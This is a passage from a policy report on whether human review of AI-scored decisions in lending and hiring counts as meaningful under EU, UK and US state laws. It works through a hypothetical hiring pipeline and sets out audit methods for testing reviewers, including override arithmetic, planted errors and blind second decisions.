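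### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to the EU's privacy, data and AI laws. The package was expected to save €5 billion by 2029 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). One amendment would have rewritten Article 22 as a list of situations in which organisations may fully automate a decision. It would also have let organisations rely on the contract exception even where a person could have taken the decision.

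EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. That change may matter less than the change to the contract exception. At present a lender has to argue that full automation is necessary, which is difficult if its competitors use loan officers. The rewrite would have removed that difficulty for most lending. But it kept the word "solely", so it would not have changed which decisions count as solely automated.

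According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the rewrite of Article 22 was dropped from the first compromise draft in the Council, where the member states negotiate. The Council agreed its formal position in October 2026. Negotiations on a final text can start only when the European Parliament has a position too, as White explains in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. For now, Article 22 applies in its original form.

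### The AI Act's different route

The EU's AI Act lists uses of AI that it treats as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, assessing creditworthiness and deciding who gets public benefits. It imposes duties on developers and deployers for these uses, which apply even if the deployer has a person review each decision.

Article 6(3) exempts a listed system from high-risk status if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making", and meets at least one of four conditions that Virginia's bill also used, such as performing a narrow procedural task or a preparatory one. Colorado's 2026 threshold has similar wording, but it depends on how much the output influenced a decision, while Article 6(3) depends mostly on the kind of task the developer intends the system to perform.

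Despite the exemption, a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means using personal data automatically to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their reliability or performance at work. Nobody in the SCHUFA case disputed that credit scoring is profiling, and ranking job applicants by predicted performance would be too. Hiring software that scores people before staff open their files is therefore high-risk under the AI Act, however carefully staff then read the files. Virginia's bill arguably excluded such software.

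This leaves fairly few exempt tools. A tool that converts CVs into a standard format should qualify. Checking whether an applicant holds a required licence is a closer case, because the task is narrow but a mistake could end her application.

Developers decide whether their own systems are exempt, so the self-classification objection to Virginia's bill applies here too. The AI Act partly addresses it by requiring a developer that claims the exemption to write down its reasons before selling the system, give them to regulators on request, and enter the system in an EU database. The Commission's omnibus proposal would have abolished the database entry, the only part of this record that outsiders can see.

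Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Uber's fraud team also needed two people to agree, but a second opinion is worth much less if the second reviewer has already seen the first one's conclusion.

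An organisation that complies with Article 14 of the AI Act may still be subject to Article 22 of the GDPR. Its overseer might monitor a credit-scoring system and step in when something looks wrong, while the system refuses most applicants without her seeing their files. Those refusals could still be solely automated decisions.

Deployers of high-risk systems must also tell people when the systems are used in decisions about them, even if only to assist. Someone who suffers a serious adverse effect from such a decision can ask for an explanation of the AI's role. A rejected applicant can therefore get information under the AI Act even when a diligent reviewer's involvement means that Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply.

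None of this helps applicants yet, because the EU postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to begin on August 2, 2026. The timetable in *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, a set of slides from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, scheduled the amendments to take effect one day before that deadline. Until December 2027, a European lender whose officers properly review AI scores has few duties specific to AI, although the rest of the GDPR still applies.

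### Britain's new rules

Britain kept the GDPR, including Article 22, in its own law after leaving the EU. Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 in February 2026, as Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* notes. Only meaningful human involvement now counts, so the British statute itself rules out token involvement, which European regulators had to exclude through guidance. When an organisation considers whether involvement was meaningful, it must take into account how far the decision was reached through profiling. That should count against a lender whose officers see little besides a score.

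Britain's bigger change was to lift most of the prohibition. An organisation can now fully automate a significant decision on almost any legal ground for using personal data if it offers the act's four safeguards, which include human intervention on request. A British bank no longer has to show that automation is necessary for a contract or get the applicant's explicit consent. The old restrictions still largely apply to decisions that use sensitive data.

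Ministers can also, with Parliament's approval, make regulations that specify what does or does not count as meaningful involvement in particular cases. They could use this power to stop companies from relying on cursory checks, or to declare that a fairly light check is enough. In the meantime, organisations can use the privacy regulator's criteria.

The British act in one respect weakens the incentive to use token reviewers, although its critics worry about them. Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications and refuses 2,000. To stay outside the rules, it needs someone to take a meaningful part in all 10,000 decisions. If it automates openly and 5% of the refused applicants ask for a human, it needs 100 reviews. Most large lenders would find open automation much cheaper. Claiming human involvement saves money mainly if the review costs almost nothing, and a review that cheap is unlikely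 to be meaningful. Regulators therefore have some reason to be suspicious when a company that makes a very large number of decisions says that people take part in all of them.

### What a company gains by claiming a reviewer

The table compares what depends on human involvement in each regime. The row for the AI Act describes the position from December 2027.

| Regime | What meaningful involvement removes | What still applies | If the review proves to be nominal |
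|---|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | The prohibition, its safeguards and the duty to explain the system's logic | General data protection duties, including an impact assessment for extensive profiling | The decision is unlawful unless an exception covers it |
| UK, Articles 22A–22D | The four safeguards and the limits on using sensitive data | General data protection duties | The decision may be lawful in itself, but the company has failed to provide the safeguards |
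| EU AI Act | Nothing, if the system is high-risk | All the high-risk duties | The company has breached the oversight duty and still has the others |

Claiming human involvement brings the largest benefit under the EU's GDPR, but also the largest risk. A lender that wrongly makes this claim will probably not have asked applicants for explicit consent, so no exception may apply. It could then face a finding that thousands of past refusals were unlawful, and a fine of up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover.

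The lender might offer the safeguards anyway and argue, as a fallback, that full automation was necessary for its loan contracts. But if it has told a court that its officers can assess every application, it cannot easily claim that only software could do the job. The Commission's version of the contract exception would have removed this problem, because it would have applied even if a person could have taken the decision. The lender would then have had less reason to exaggerate what its officers do.

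## One hiring process under each test

An employer receives 10,000 applications for 50 jobs. Its software scores and ranks the applicants, and recruiters open the files of the top 500 and hire 50 of those applicants. A human makes every hire, but nobody opens the files of 9,500 of the 9,950 rejected applicants, or about 95%.

The numbers are invented, but the process is realistic. Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), tells applicants in *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) that an employer may reject anyone who scores below a set threshold before a recruiter can review the application. *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO's report on what it found when it questioned employers, cites a survey of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel staff in which 37% said they fully automated rejections. A background-checking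 company ran that survey, so the figure is only a rough guide.

### Which decision counts

If the decision is the hire, people made all 50 decisions, and a test based on human involvement would not cover the process. If each rejection is a decision, software alone made 9,500 of them. If the ranking is a decision, software made one about each of the 10,000 applicants, including the 50 who got jobs.

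Some of the laws expressly include refusals. The Virginia General Assembly's bill covered decisions that significantly affect "the provision or denial" of access to employment. The Colorado General Assembly's 2026 act gives rights to people whom a decision denies "selection for" an opportunity. The employer can argue that only hires count, since 9,950 people were bound to miss out on its 50 jobs and it never decided anything about most of them individually, but this wording weakens that argument.

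Virginia's bill excluded anyone acting in an "employment context." If that included job applicants, the bill would not have covered this example. The exclusion more plausibly refers to existing employees, since listing access to employment would otherwise serve little purpose.

A better argument for the employer is that people took part in every rejection, because they set the software's criteria and chose to open only 500 files. The ICO rejects a similar argument about the recruiters and psychologists who often help to configure scoring tools. In its view, their work is not meaningful involvement, because it happens long before any decision about a particular person and cannot change that person's result. The same seems true of the cut-off, since whoever set it at 500 knew nothing about the applicant in 501st place. The employer's argument is stronger for a rule that every applicant must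 hold a nursing licence, because a person chose the reason for the rejection and the software only applied it.

The ICO therefore looks at each rejection separately. It says human involvement "must be applied to every candidate, not just those who score highly". An employer that does not want to do this can instead automate the decisions openly and offer the safeguards British law requires.

In the EU, the SCHUFA ruling on credit scores also gives some support for counting the ranking itself. Research for Change's *Hidden Risks of Automated Decision-Making* suggests that the ruling could apply to a recruiter who profiles and screens candidates before passing them to an employer. The ruling is less certain to apply here, where the employer runs its own software.

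### Binns and Veale on decisions with several stages

In *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021), Reuben Binns and Michael Veale analysed how Article 22 of the GDPR applies to processes that mix automated and manual stages. They identified five complications, and the hiring example has all of them.

- An organisation can have adequate human input in general and still leave some people entirely to the software. However well the recruiters read 500 files, that does nothing for the other 9,500 applicants.
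- It is unclear which step is "the decision".
- Article 22 covers only decisions with significant effects, and it is unclear whether potential effects are enough. The ranking could have ended anyone's chances, but it did no harm to the applicant in 300th place, whose file a recruiter then read.
- An early automated step can rule out a later result, whatever people do afterwards. No amount of care by the recruiters could get the applicant in 7,000th place a job.
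- Looking only at the last step can distract from the importance of earlier ones. A recruiter who opens a file knowing that the software ranked it 12th may read it more generously than one ranked 480th.

Mireille Hildebrandt, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, thought the fifth complication was perhaps the most significant, because earlier automated steps shape the final decision-maker's choices. She also warned that a law limited to data-driven systems would miss simpler software that does the same thing. Virginia's bill had this gap because it covered only systems based on machine learning. It would not have applied to an employer that ranked applicants by counting keywords, even if the same 9,500 files were left unopened.

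Binns and Veale concluded that courts and regulators would struggle to produce clear, fair and consistent interpretations for many realistic cases. *Can algorithmic recruitment systems lawfully utilise automated decision-making in the EU?*, written before the SCHUFA ruling, also found no settled view of what counts as an automated decision in hiring.

The ICO's approach improves on that, at least for Britain. It deals with the first complication directly and gives a workable answer to the second. Under it, employers have to send any notice due before the software runs to all 10,000 applicants, because nobody yet knows who will fall below 500th place. But it does little about the fifth complication, because once a recruiter has properly weighed up a file, her involvement counts as meaningful even if the rank affected how she read it.

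### Thirty seconds per file

Suppose the employer changes the process and has a recruiter open all 10,000 files, spending 30 seconds on each with its score displayed beside it. This takes about 83 hours, or roughly two weeks of one person's time. The change may not require more staff, because reading the top 500 files for ten minutes each also takes about 83 hours.

Now a human has seen every applicant, but 30 seconds is enough for a recruiter to check whether someone has a licence and hardly enough to assess a career. The 30 seconds is also an average, and recruiters may divide their time unevenly. If they spend five minutes on each of the top 500 applicants within the same 83 hours, they have about 16 seconds for each of the others.

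In a similar example from the ICO, a hiring tool labels candidates red, amber or green and also shows their answers. The manager's training says to review all the scores, but he concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers those rejections solely automated.

A recruiter who spends 30 seconds on every file has a stronger claim to meaningful involvement than that manager, but perhaps only slightly. The ICO sets no minimum time and instead asks whether she can exercise real influence over the result. If she sometimes interviews people whom the software ranked near the bottom, the employer can reasonably argue that her involvement is meaningful. If she never does, her 83 hours of work may have had no effect on the result.

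In Colorado, the employer must prove this. The attorney general adopted final rules on November 19, 2026, according to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters. Rule 6.2 keeps the presumption that a score or rank influenced the decision if the deployer reviewed it before or during the decision. An employer that displays the score beside every file therefore probably triggers the presumption for all 10,000 applicants. Staney advises that the employer needs evidence of what else the recruiter looked at, how much time she had and whether she had authority to disagree to rebut the presumption. Thirty seconds per file would not help the employer show that she had enough time.

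The presumption fits the original process less well, because perhaps nobody looked at the lower part of the ranking. But the ranking seems to meet the act's own test without the presumption, because it determined which applications anyone read. The act excludes software that only organises applications for human review, but the employer cannot rely on that exclusion for the 9,500 applications that no human reviewed.

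### A summary instead of the file

In another version, a language model summarises each file, and the recruiter reads the summary and the score without opening the file. She can read about 100 words in 30 seconds, so the work takes no longer than before, and she can give the summary and the score her full attention.

But everything the recruiter reads comes from AI. If the summary omits a project that closely matched the job, she can't notice, however careful she is. With the file open, she could at least have found a reason to disagree with the score. Because the AI supplies both the summary and the score, the two will often agree, and their agreement is weak evidence that the score is right.

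The tests treat this version differently. Kupor's memo fairly clearly allows a federal official to use an AI summary but requires the official to review the underlying record too. The two standards that the Colorado Department of Law proposed in August were whether the decision-maker "saw the primary evidence" and whether she had analysed information independent of the output. A recruiter who reads only summaries fails both. California requires her to analyse the output together with other relevant information. An employer that bought the scoring and summarising tools separately might argue that the summary counts as that other information, but the argument is weak when the file itself was available.

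Virginia's bill is the easiest to satisfy because it required "meaningful consideration by a human" without specifying what the human must consider. A recruiter who studies the summary closely has arguably met that requirement, even on the broad reading of the bill.

The employer could also hide the score from its recruiters and show them only the summary. New York City's law concerns scores, classifications and recommendations, and a plain summary is not clearly any of these. The summary might also qualify for Colorado's exclusion for summaries. The employer might therefore avoid both laws, even though its recruiters would depend on the AI for everything they knew about the applicants.

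### The three versions compared

The table applies each test to the rejection of one applicant, whom the software ranked 7,000th. It assumes that each law applies to the employer, so for the federal test the employer is a federal agency. It sets aside Virginia's exclusions, including the one for preparatory tasks, which could exempt the ranking from that bill. The entries are interpretations of the texts, not rulings, and "disputed" means both sides have a plausible argument.

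| Test | Recruiters open only the top 500 files | A recruiter opens every file for 30 seconds, with the score displayed | The recruiter reads only an AI summary and the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia's bill, narrow reading | Disputed: nobody read her file, but people oversaw the process | Not covered: a person reviewed her file | Not covered: a person was involved |
| Virginia's bill, broad reading | Covered: nobody considered her application | Disputed: 30 seconds may not be "meaningful consideration" | Disputed: considering the summary may be enough |
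| Federal test | Covered: her rank was the only ground | Disputed: the official may have judged the record or just ratified the score | Covered: the official never checked the record |
| Colorado 2024 | Covered: her rank settled the outcome | Covered: the score could alter the outcome | Covered: the score and summary could alter the outcome |
| Colorado 2026 | Covered: her rank kept recruiters from reading her file | Disputed: the state presumes influence, but the employer can rebut this | Covered: the recruiter had no independent evidence |
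| California | Covered: no human took part in her rejection | Disputed: the recruiter may not have analysed the file | Covered: the recruiter analysed only AI outputs |
| New York City | Covered: the employer relied solely on her rank | Disputed: it depends on the weight of the score | Disputed: the summary may have outweighed the score |
| EU GDPR | Covered: software alone settled her rejection | Disputed: the review may be a token gesture | Disputed: the recruiter had real authority but not all the relevant data |
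| UK | Covered: nobody had real influence over her result | Disputed: the ICO might call it a glance | Disputed: the recruiter could change the result but relied on AI for the facts |

When recruiters open only the top 500 files, whether each rejection counts as a decision matters more than the differences in wording between the tests. If only the hires counted as decisions, most of the "covered" entries in that column would be open to challenge. When a recruiter opens every file, most of the answers are disputed because they depend on how she used the 30 seconds she spent on each file.

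Only Colorado's 2024 law gives the same result throughout, because its test was whether the output could alter the decision, regardless of what the recruiter did. Under the narrow reading of Virginia's bill, an employer could have exempted the process with about 83 hours of work.

The answers also depend on the applicant. Suppose that in the original process a recruiter spent ten minutes on the file of the applicant in 300th place, considered it properly and rejected her. California's rules and the British safeguards would probably not cover that rejection, but they would cover the rejection of the applicant in 7,000th place. Neither applicant could tell from a rejection letter whether anyone had read her application.

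## What makes human review meaningful, and how to test it

Most of the disputed results in the hiring example depend on what a recruiter did in 30 seconds. Regulators in Britain, California and Colorado have each described what they expect of a human reviewer, and their criteria overlap a good deal. But an organisation can document that it meets most of these criteria without showing that its reviewers ever catch a mistake, so testing whether they do requires examining the decisions themselves.

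### What regulators ask of a reviewer

Britain's criteria for reviewing automated decision-making (ADM) come from the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, a draft dated March 31, 2026. The ICO wants a reviewer to assess the decision while she can still affect it, have the authority and ability to change it, understand the system's logic and limitations, and take the relevant data into account. She should do this for every decision, so ad hoc spot checks are not enough.

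The guidance still seems to be a draft. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on May 29, and its November 13 report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), refers to the guidance as forthcoming. According to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the guidance will also inform a statutory code of practice, so the criteria could eventually carry more legal weight.

California's privacy rules are already final, and their criteria for a reviewer appear in the table below.

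Colorado has two sets of criteria for human involvement. A company can use the first to show that a person's own judgement determined the outcome, which may take the decision outside the act. The second applies when the act covers a decision and the person affected asks for a human to reconsider it. Staney quotes the first set from the rules the attorney general adopted in November, which he describes as not yet final. The last column of the table mostly follows the August draft, as Ogletree Deakins (2026) and Byte Back (2026) summarise it. Staney confirms that the November version has the same deadline and a ban on AI assistance.

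| Element | UK draft guidance | California's privacy rules | Colorado, to show that a person decided | Colorado, review after an adverse outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Discretion to alter the decision and the ability to influence the outcome | Authority to change the decision | Authority to conduct her own review | Authority to approve, modify or override |
| Competence | Training and qualifications to understand the system | Knows how to interpret the output | Expertise in the subject | Subject knowledge that matches the stakes, and training on the system |
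| Underlying record | The data and factors behind the decision | Other relevant information besides the output | Substantial information other than the output | May include new evidence from the applicant |
| Time | Not listed | Not listed | "Time reasonably necessary" for the review | 45 days to finish, with no minimum per case |
| Independence | Not listed | Not listed | Analysis independent of the output | Someone other than the original decision-maker where feasible, without AI assistance |
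| Timing | Before the decision applies to the person | Before the decision | Before the decision | Afterwards, on request |

Authority is the easiest element to document, because a job description or software permissions can show that a reviewer may change a result. The ICO lists the ability to influence the outcome separately from authority. A loan officer who needs a manager's signature to depart from the AI's recommendation, but not to follow it, has authority to disagree but will seldom use it. Colorado's August draft would have shielded appeal reviewers from managerial pressure. To learn whether a company's policy against such pressure works, an inspector has to find out what happened to employees who overrode the AI.

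A reviewer's competence can mean knowledge of the system or of the subject. The ICO's draft stresses the system, while Colorado's first set of criteria stresses the subject. A nurse who reviews AI decisions about home care may recognise a bad refusal without knowing how the software works. A data analyst may notice that the software handles an unusual type of patient badly but cannot judge a care plan. Colorado's appeal reviewers would need both kinds of knowledge. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), the text of the August draft, would help with the first by having developers explain, where appropriate, how to find the main factors behind an output. Training records show that a reviewer attended a course, but not that she has either kind of knowledge.

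The regulators differ more on what the reviewer should examine. The ICO asks the reviewer to consider the data and factors "on which the decision was based". In one of its examples, a personnel manager reviews data from an automated clocking-in system and then warns an employee about lateness, which the ICO counts as meaningful involvement. But if the clock was faulty, the manager reviewed the same faulty data. In 2019 the ICO had said that reviewers should also take account of "other additional factors". The Dutch regulator's 2025 guidance similarly asks for factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). Requiring these further factors seems the better standard, because a reviewer who sees only the system's inputs can correct how it used them but can't find relevant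 information it lacked. Software logs can show whether a reviewer opened other documents, but not whether she thought about them.

Only Colorado lists time as a criterion, though a reviewer without enough time can hardly use her authority or her access to the file. Colorado also requires independence, which gets little attention elsewhere, and uses the term in two senses. Before a decision, it means analysing information other than the AI output. On appeal, it mainly means that the reviewer is neither the person who made the original decision nor that person's subordinate. An organisation chart can show that a reviewer is independent in this second sense, but not that she analyses other information, since a new reviewer who sees the score and the earlier rejection may simply follow them.

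The ban on AI assistance should help with this, but its scope is uncertain. Byte Back describes the August version as a ban on using automated decision-making technology, a term that excludes tools that only summarise. Under that wording, a reviewer could perhaps read an AI summary instead of the file.

Timestamps can usually show whether a review came before the decision took effect. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) calls review before that point "human involvement" and later review on request "human intervention". The ICO wants much the same qualities in both reviewers, but it also wants the later reviewer to have access to all the original facts and consider any new evidence from the applicant. A British organisation generally has a month to respond to a request, or up to three months in complex cases. By then an employer may have filled the job, so a thorough review after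 a rejection can be worth less to an applicant than a shorter one before it.

Colorado requires the later review only where it is commercially reasonable. The August draft presumed it was reasonable after a "severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need", but let the company rebut this by showing that a review could not change the outcome. That is fair if the applicant lacks a legally required licence. To avoid a review in less clear cases, the company would have to predict its result.

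*Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, whose author runs a compliance firm, argues that regulators can observe procedure, such as whether a company assigned and trained an overseer, but that procedure is a poor proxy for the overseer's ability to override the system. It says this ability decays "precisely when the system is good", presumably because reviewers get less practice at finding errors. Employers' own descriptions are not much more reliable. The ICO questioned more than 30 employers about their recruitment tools, and Inside Privacy (2026) reports that many said the tools supported human decisions when there was often no meaningful human involvement.

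### Why the override rate is not enough

The override rate, the share of AI recommendations that reviewers change, is the most obvious statistic to ask for and is easy to calculate from ordinary records. But it combines overrides of correct recommendations with overrides of wrong ones.

For yes-or-no decisions, three quantities determine how much a review achieves. Let *a* be the AI's error rate, *d* the share of its errors that reviewers correct, and *f* the share of its correct outputs that they wrongly change. Then:

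- override rate = *ad* + (1 − *a*)*f*
- final error rate = *a*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *a*)*f*

The first term of the override rate is useful corrections, and the second is new mistakes. The final error rate adds those new mistakes to the AI errors that reviewers missed. The table applies the formulas to two invented reviews of 10,000 decisions each.

| | Review A | Review B |
|---|---|---|
| AI's error rate (*a*) | 5% | 1% |
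| Share of errors corrected (*d*) | 20% | 80% |
| Share of correct outputs wrongly changed (*f*) | 1% | 0.1% |
| Errors before review | 500 | 100 |
| Errors that reviewers correct | 100 | 80 |
| New errors that reviewers introduce | 95 | about 10 |
| Total overrides | 195 | about 90 |
| Errors after review | 495 | about 30 |

Review A has more than twice as many overrides, but it removes only five errors overall, because reviewers introduce almost as many errors as they correct. Review B removes about 70. A regulator who ranked the two companies by override rate would put them in the wrong order.

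A more accurate AI also needs better reviewers. Review reduces errors only if *ad* is greater than (1 − *a*)*f*, which means that *d* must be more than (1 − *a*)/*a* times *f*. Reviewers must be more than 19 times as likely to change a wrong output as a right one if the AI's error rate is 5%, and more than 99 times as likely if it is 1%. The reviewers in Review A have a ratio of 20, which is barely enough for their own system. If they reviewed the better AI from Review B, they would correct 20 of its 100 errors and introduce 99 new ones, leaving 179. A company that upgrades its AI and keeps the same reviewers could therefore end up with more errors than if it had no review.

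Even for a single AI system, the same override rate can leave very different numbers of errors. If the AI makes 500 errors in 10,000 decisions and reviewers override 195 of those decisions, 305 errors remain if every override corrects an error, and 695 if every override replaces a correct decision with a wrong one.

A very low override rate can still be informative if the AI's error rate is known. Reviewers correct at most one error per override, so *d* can't exceed the override rate divided by *a*. If an AI errs in 5% of cases and reviewers override it in 0.5%, they correct at most a tenth of its errors. The same override rate would be unremarkable for an AI that errs in 0.6% of cases. Companies that defend a low override rate by saying their system is accurate should therefore be able to show how they measured its accuracy.

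Colorado's criteria give overrides more weight than this arithmetic supports. Under the November rules, a company can use a decision that was "not consistent with" the AI output as evidence to rebut the presumption that the output influenced that decision. This is reasonable evidence about that one decision, but it would be weak evidence about the company's others, because a reviewer who disagrees occasionally may still accept everything else without reading it.

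The August draft also treated a reversal on appeal as sufficient to show that the human review was meaningful. This rule does little harm to applicants who win their appeals, but a company could reverse a few rejections at random, and each reversal would meet the test.

The ICO sensibly advises organisations to monitor the results of reviews that people request, since frequent reversals may indicate a problem with the system. However, people who appeal are not a random sample of those refused. Suppose a lender refuses 2,000 applicants, 100 of them appeal, and reviewers reverse 30 refusals. The reversal rate is 30% among those who appealed and 1.5% among everyone refused. The share of mistaken refusals could be higher than either figure, because people who don't understand why they were refused may not appeal.

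All of these calculations require someone to know which decisions were right. A benefits agency can often check this by comparing a claimant's documents with the rules. But a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, and in hiring there may be no single right answer. The formulas also count every error equally, although wrongly refusing someone housing is much worse than wrongly calling her for a second interview. A company should calculate the rates separately for approvals and refusals, and for different groups of applicants, because reviewers may correct most errors against one group and few against another.

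### Planted errors

An auditor could estimate *d* by rechecking a random sample of past decisions, but this takes a lot of work if the AI is accurate. With an error rate of 1%, she would have to recheck about 10,000 decisions to find 100 errors. A quicker method is to plant errors by giving reviewers some cases in which she already knows the AI output is wrong. Airport security services test their staff similarly, by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of luggage.

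The number of planted errors needed depends on how precise an estimate the auditor wants. If reviewers catch 16 out of 20, the estimate of *d* is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. If they catch 80 out of 100, the interval narrows to between 71% and 87%. An auditor who wants to be within five percentage points needs about 250 planted errors. These figures hold only if the errors are equally hard to spot and catching one does not make reviewers more alert to the next.

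An auditor can detect nominal review with much smaller samples. A reviewer who catches half of all errors has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of missing ten in a row. So if an employee approves ten planted errors, the auditor can be fairly sure that the employee isn't checking the output properly. The company could split 100 planted errors evenly among ten reviewers to find out which of them catch almost nothing, though it would have too little data to rank the rest.

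The main weakness of this method is that planted errors may not resemble real ones. Reviewers will probably notice that the AI approved a loan for someone with no income, but they may miss that it misread a gap in employment caused by illness. The auditor can only plant the kinds of mistakes she has thought of. She can reduce this problem by reusing real errors found through appeals, with the names and details changed.

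Planting errors may also make reviewers look harder for them, because they see more errors than usual. If the AI's own error rate is 1%, adding 100 errors to a batch of 10,000 decisions doubles the number. The auditor could plant fewer errors and run the test for longer.

A reviewer who rejected every output would catch all the planted errors, so the auditor also has to measure *f* by including outputs that she knows are correct. This requires a larger sample, because *f* is usually small. If reviewers wrongly change one correct output in a thousand, a test with 1,000 correct outputs will produce one mistake on average, too few to distinguish a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2%.

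A planted error must not harm a real applicant. The auditor can use fictional applications or have the software restore the correct result before anyone acts on the test decision.

### Blind second decisions

In a blind second decision, another qualified person decides the same case from the underlying record without seeing the AI output. The company then compares the two decisions to test whether the AI influenced the original reviewer. Under OPM's rule on what justifies a federal hiring decision, the answer to that question rests largely on the official's own account.

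Suppose reviewers who see the AI's recommendations agree with them in 98% of cases, while people who decide a random sample of the same cases without seeing the recommendations agree in 80%. The 18-point gap suggests that seeing the recommendation changed the result in at least 18% of cases. In a sample of 500 cases, chance could move the gap by about four points in either direction, so the influence is clearly real. If both groups had agreed with the AI in 98% of cases, the company would have good evidence that its reviewers reach their own conclusions and that the AI is usually right. This evidence would help a company in Colorado whose decisions nearly always match an accurate tool's recommendations.

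The AI's influence may improve decisions if the AI is more accurate than the blind reviewers. To find out, the company has to establish the right answer in the cases where the two groups disagree, perhaps by asking a panel of experts. Even without this step, the test is useful for a law that depends on how much the output influenced a decision, since such a law applies whether the influence was good or bad.

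The two groups must also be comparable. If the company gives the blind decisions to its most experienced staff, the gap may reflect their experience rather than the absence of the AI output. Blind reviewers also need the original file, not an AI summary of it. It helps to have two people decide some of the same cases blind, so the company knows how often reviewers disagree without the AI before it attributes every difference to the AI.

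It is cheaper to have the reviewer herself record a provisional decision before she opens the AI output. A company in Colorado might do this to rebut the presumption. The company can then see how often she changes her mind and in which direction. But she knows the output is coming and may put less effort into her first answer, especially if nobody checks it.

### Review time

Most case-management software records when a reviewer opened a file and when she decided. These records can show that a review was inadequate, but not that it was good. A reviewer who closed a 12-page file after 15 seconds did not read it, but one who took ten minutes may have read it carefully or spent the time on something else.

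Outsiders can sometimes estimate review time without the logs. Six reviewers who each work seven hours a day have a total of 2,520 minutes. If they decide 1,260 applications a day, they can spend at most two minutes on each on average, even if they take no breaks. This is one of the few practical tests a regulator can do on paper, because it requires only the number of staff and the number of decisions.

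The distribution of review times is more revealing than the average. Reviewers who engage with the cases should take longer over complicated files and those where the AI output conflicts with the evidence. If they take about 20 seconds regardless of the length of the file, they are probably looking only at the output, although this pattern can have an innocent explanation, such as a rule that makes one fact decisive in every case. Review times also become less useful as evidence when employees know that managers judge them by their speed. A three-minute minimum, for example, would mainly lead employees to keep files open for three minutes, whether or not they reviewed them more carefully.

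### Cases just above and below a cut-off

Many AI systems turn a numerical score into a recommendation by applying a cut-off. Suppose a lender's software recommends approval for applicants who score 60 or more and refusal for those who score less. Applicants who score 59 and 60 should be almost equally creditworthy, but the loan officer sees "refuse" on one file and "approve" on the other. If officers approve 15% of the applicants who score 59 and 85% of those who score 60, the label seems to determine most of these decisions. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

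Crenshaw, for the US Chamber of Commerce, objected to Colorado's presumption on the grounds that agreement between a tool and a reviewer shows correlation, not causation. This comparison partly answers that objection. Over the whole range of scores, officers might agree with the software because both recognise good applicants, but that can't explain a sudden jump of 70 percentage points between two nearly identical groups. The comparison also uses existing records, so reviewers can't change their behaviour for the test. With 200 applicants at each score, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points.

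The jump could have another cause if something else changes at the cut-off. For example, the lender might send files below 60 to a stricter team, or ask those applicants for more documents. Staff might also adjust borderline scores for applicants they already favour, in which case applicants at 60 would actually be better candidates than those at 59. An auditor can check for this by comparing the incomes and debts of the two groups, and by looking for an unusual number of applicants just above the line.

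The absence of a jump does not prove that reviewers are independent. Officers who see the exact score might base every decision on it but ignore the cut-off, approving applicants gradually more often as the score rises. The comparison also applies only to borderline cases. A loan officer might follow the label when an applicant scores 59 or 60, because the case could reasonably go either way, but overrule it when the file shows that a score of 30 is plainly wrong. To find out, the lender would have to plant some wrong scores far from the cut-off.

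## What records show about human review in working systems

Few organisations publish the results of planted-error tests or blind second decisions, so outsiders mostly have to judge reviewers from records made for other purposes. *Humanwashing* proposes asking people who check AI outputs how often they override them, and watching them at work. For now, most of the public evidence comes from a British regulator's conversations with employers and from US audits, inquiries and lawsuits about health insurance. This evidence mostly reflects poorly on reviewers, but a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania provides the best evidence in their favour.

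### Hiring managers in Britain

The ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, published in March 2026, draws on evidence from more than 30 employers that volunteered to talk to the regulator between March 2025 and January 2026. Many of their tools gave each candidate a suitability score. Employers generally told hiring managers to look at the scores, usually on a dashboard, and then manually select candidates for the next stage. Most employers called the tools decision support on the basis of this manual step.

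The ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. Some managers rubber-stamped the low scores, and in other cases nobody intervened. Employers could not consistently show how they stopped managers relying too heavily on scores when there were many applications. The ICO concluded that many employers were probably making solely automated decisions, with fewer safeguards than the law requires.

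The managers may have been following their instructions. A manager told to select candidates for the next stage needs to consider only those she might select, so she can reject the rest without considering them. An employer that wants a person to consider every rejection has to ask for that explicitly and allow time for it.

The ICO describes its work as "not an audit or investigation". It did not publish review times, override rates, or the number of employers with inadequate review. Employers that volunteer may be more confident of their compliance than others, so practice elsewhere could be worse, but this is a guess. The findings also do not show that the scores were wrong.

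The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment from the same month, includes figures from a government survey of organisations that had adopted AI. In the survey, 84% said they checked the AI's outputs, 67% reported significant checking and only 2% reported no oversight. These figures warrant caution because they are self-reported and include AI uses that involve no decisions about people. There was also a gap between what employers in the recruitment study said and what they did, and those employers could sincerely have given the same answers as the survey respondents.

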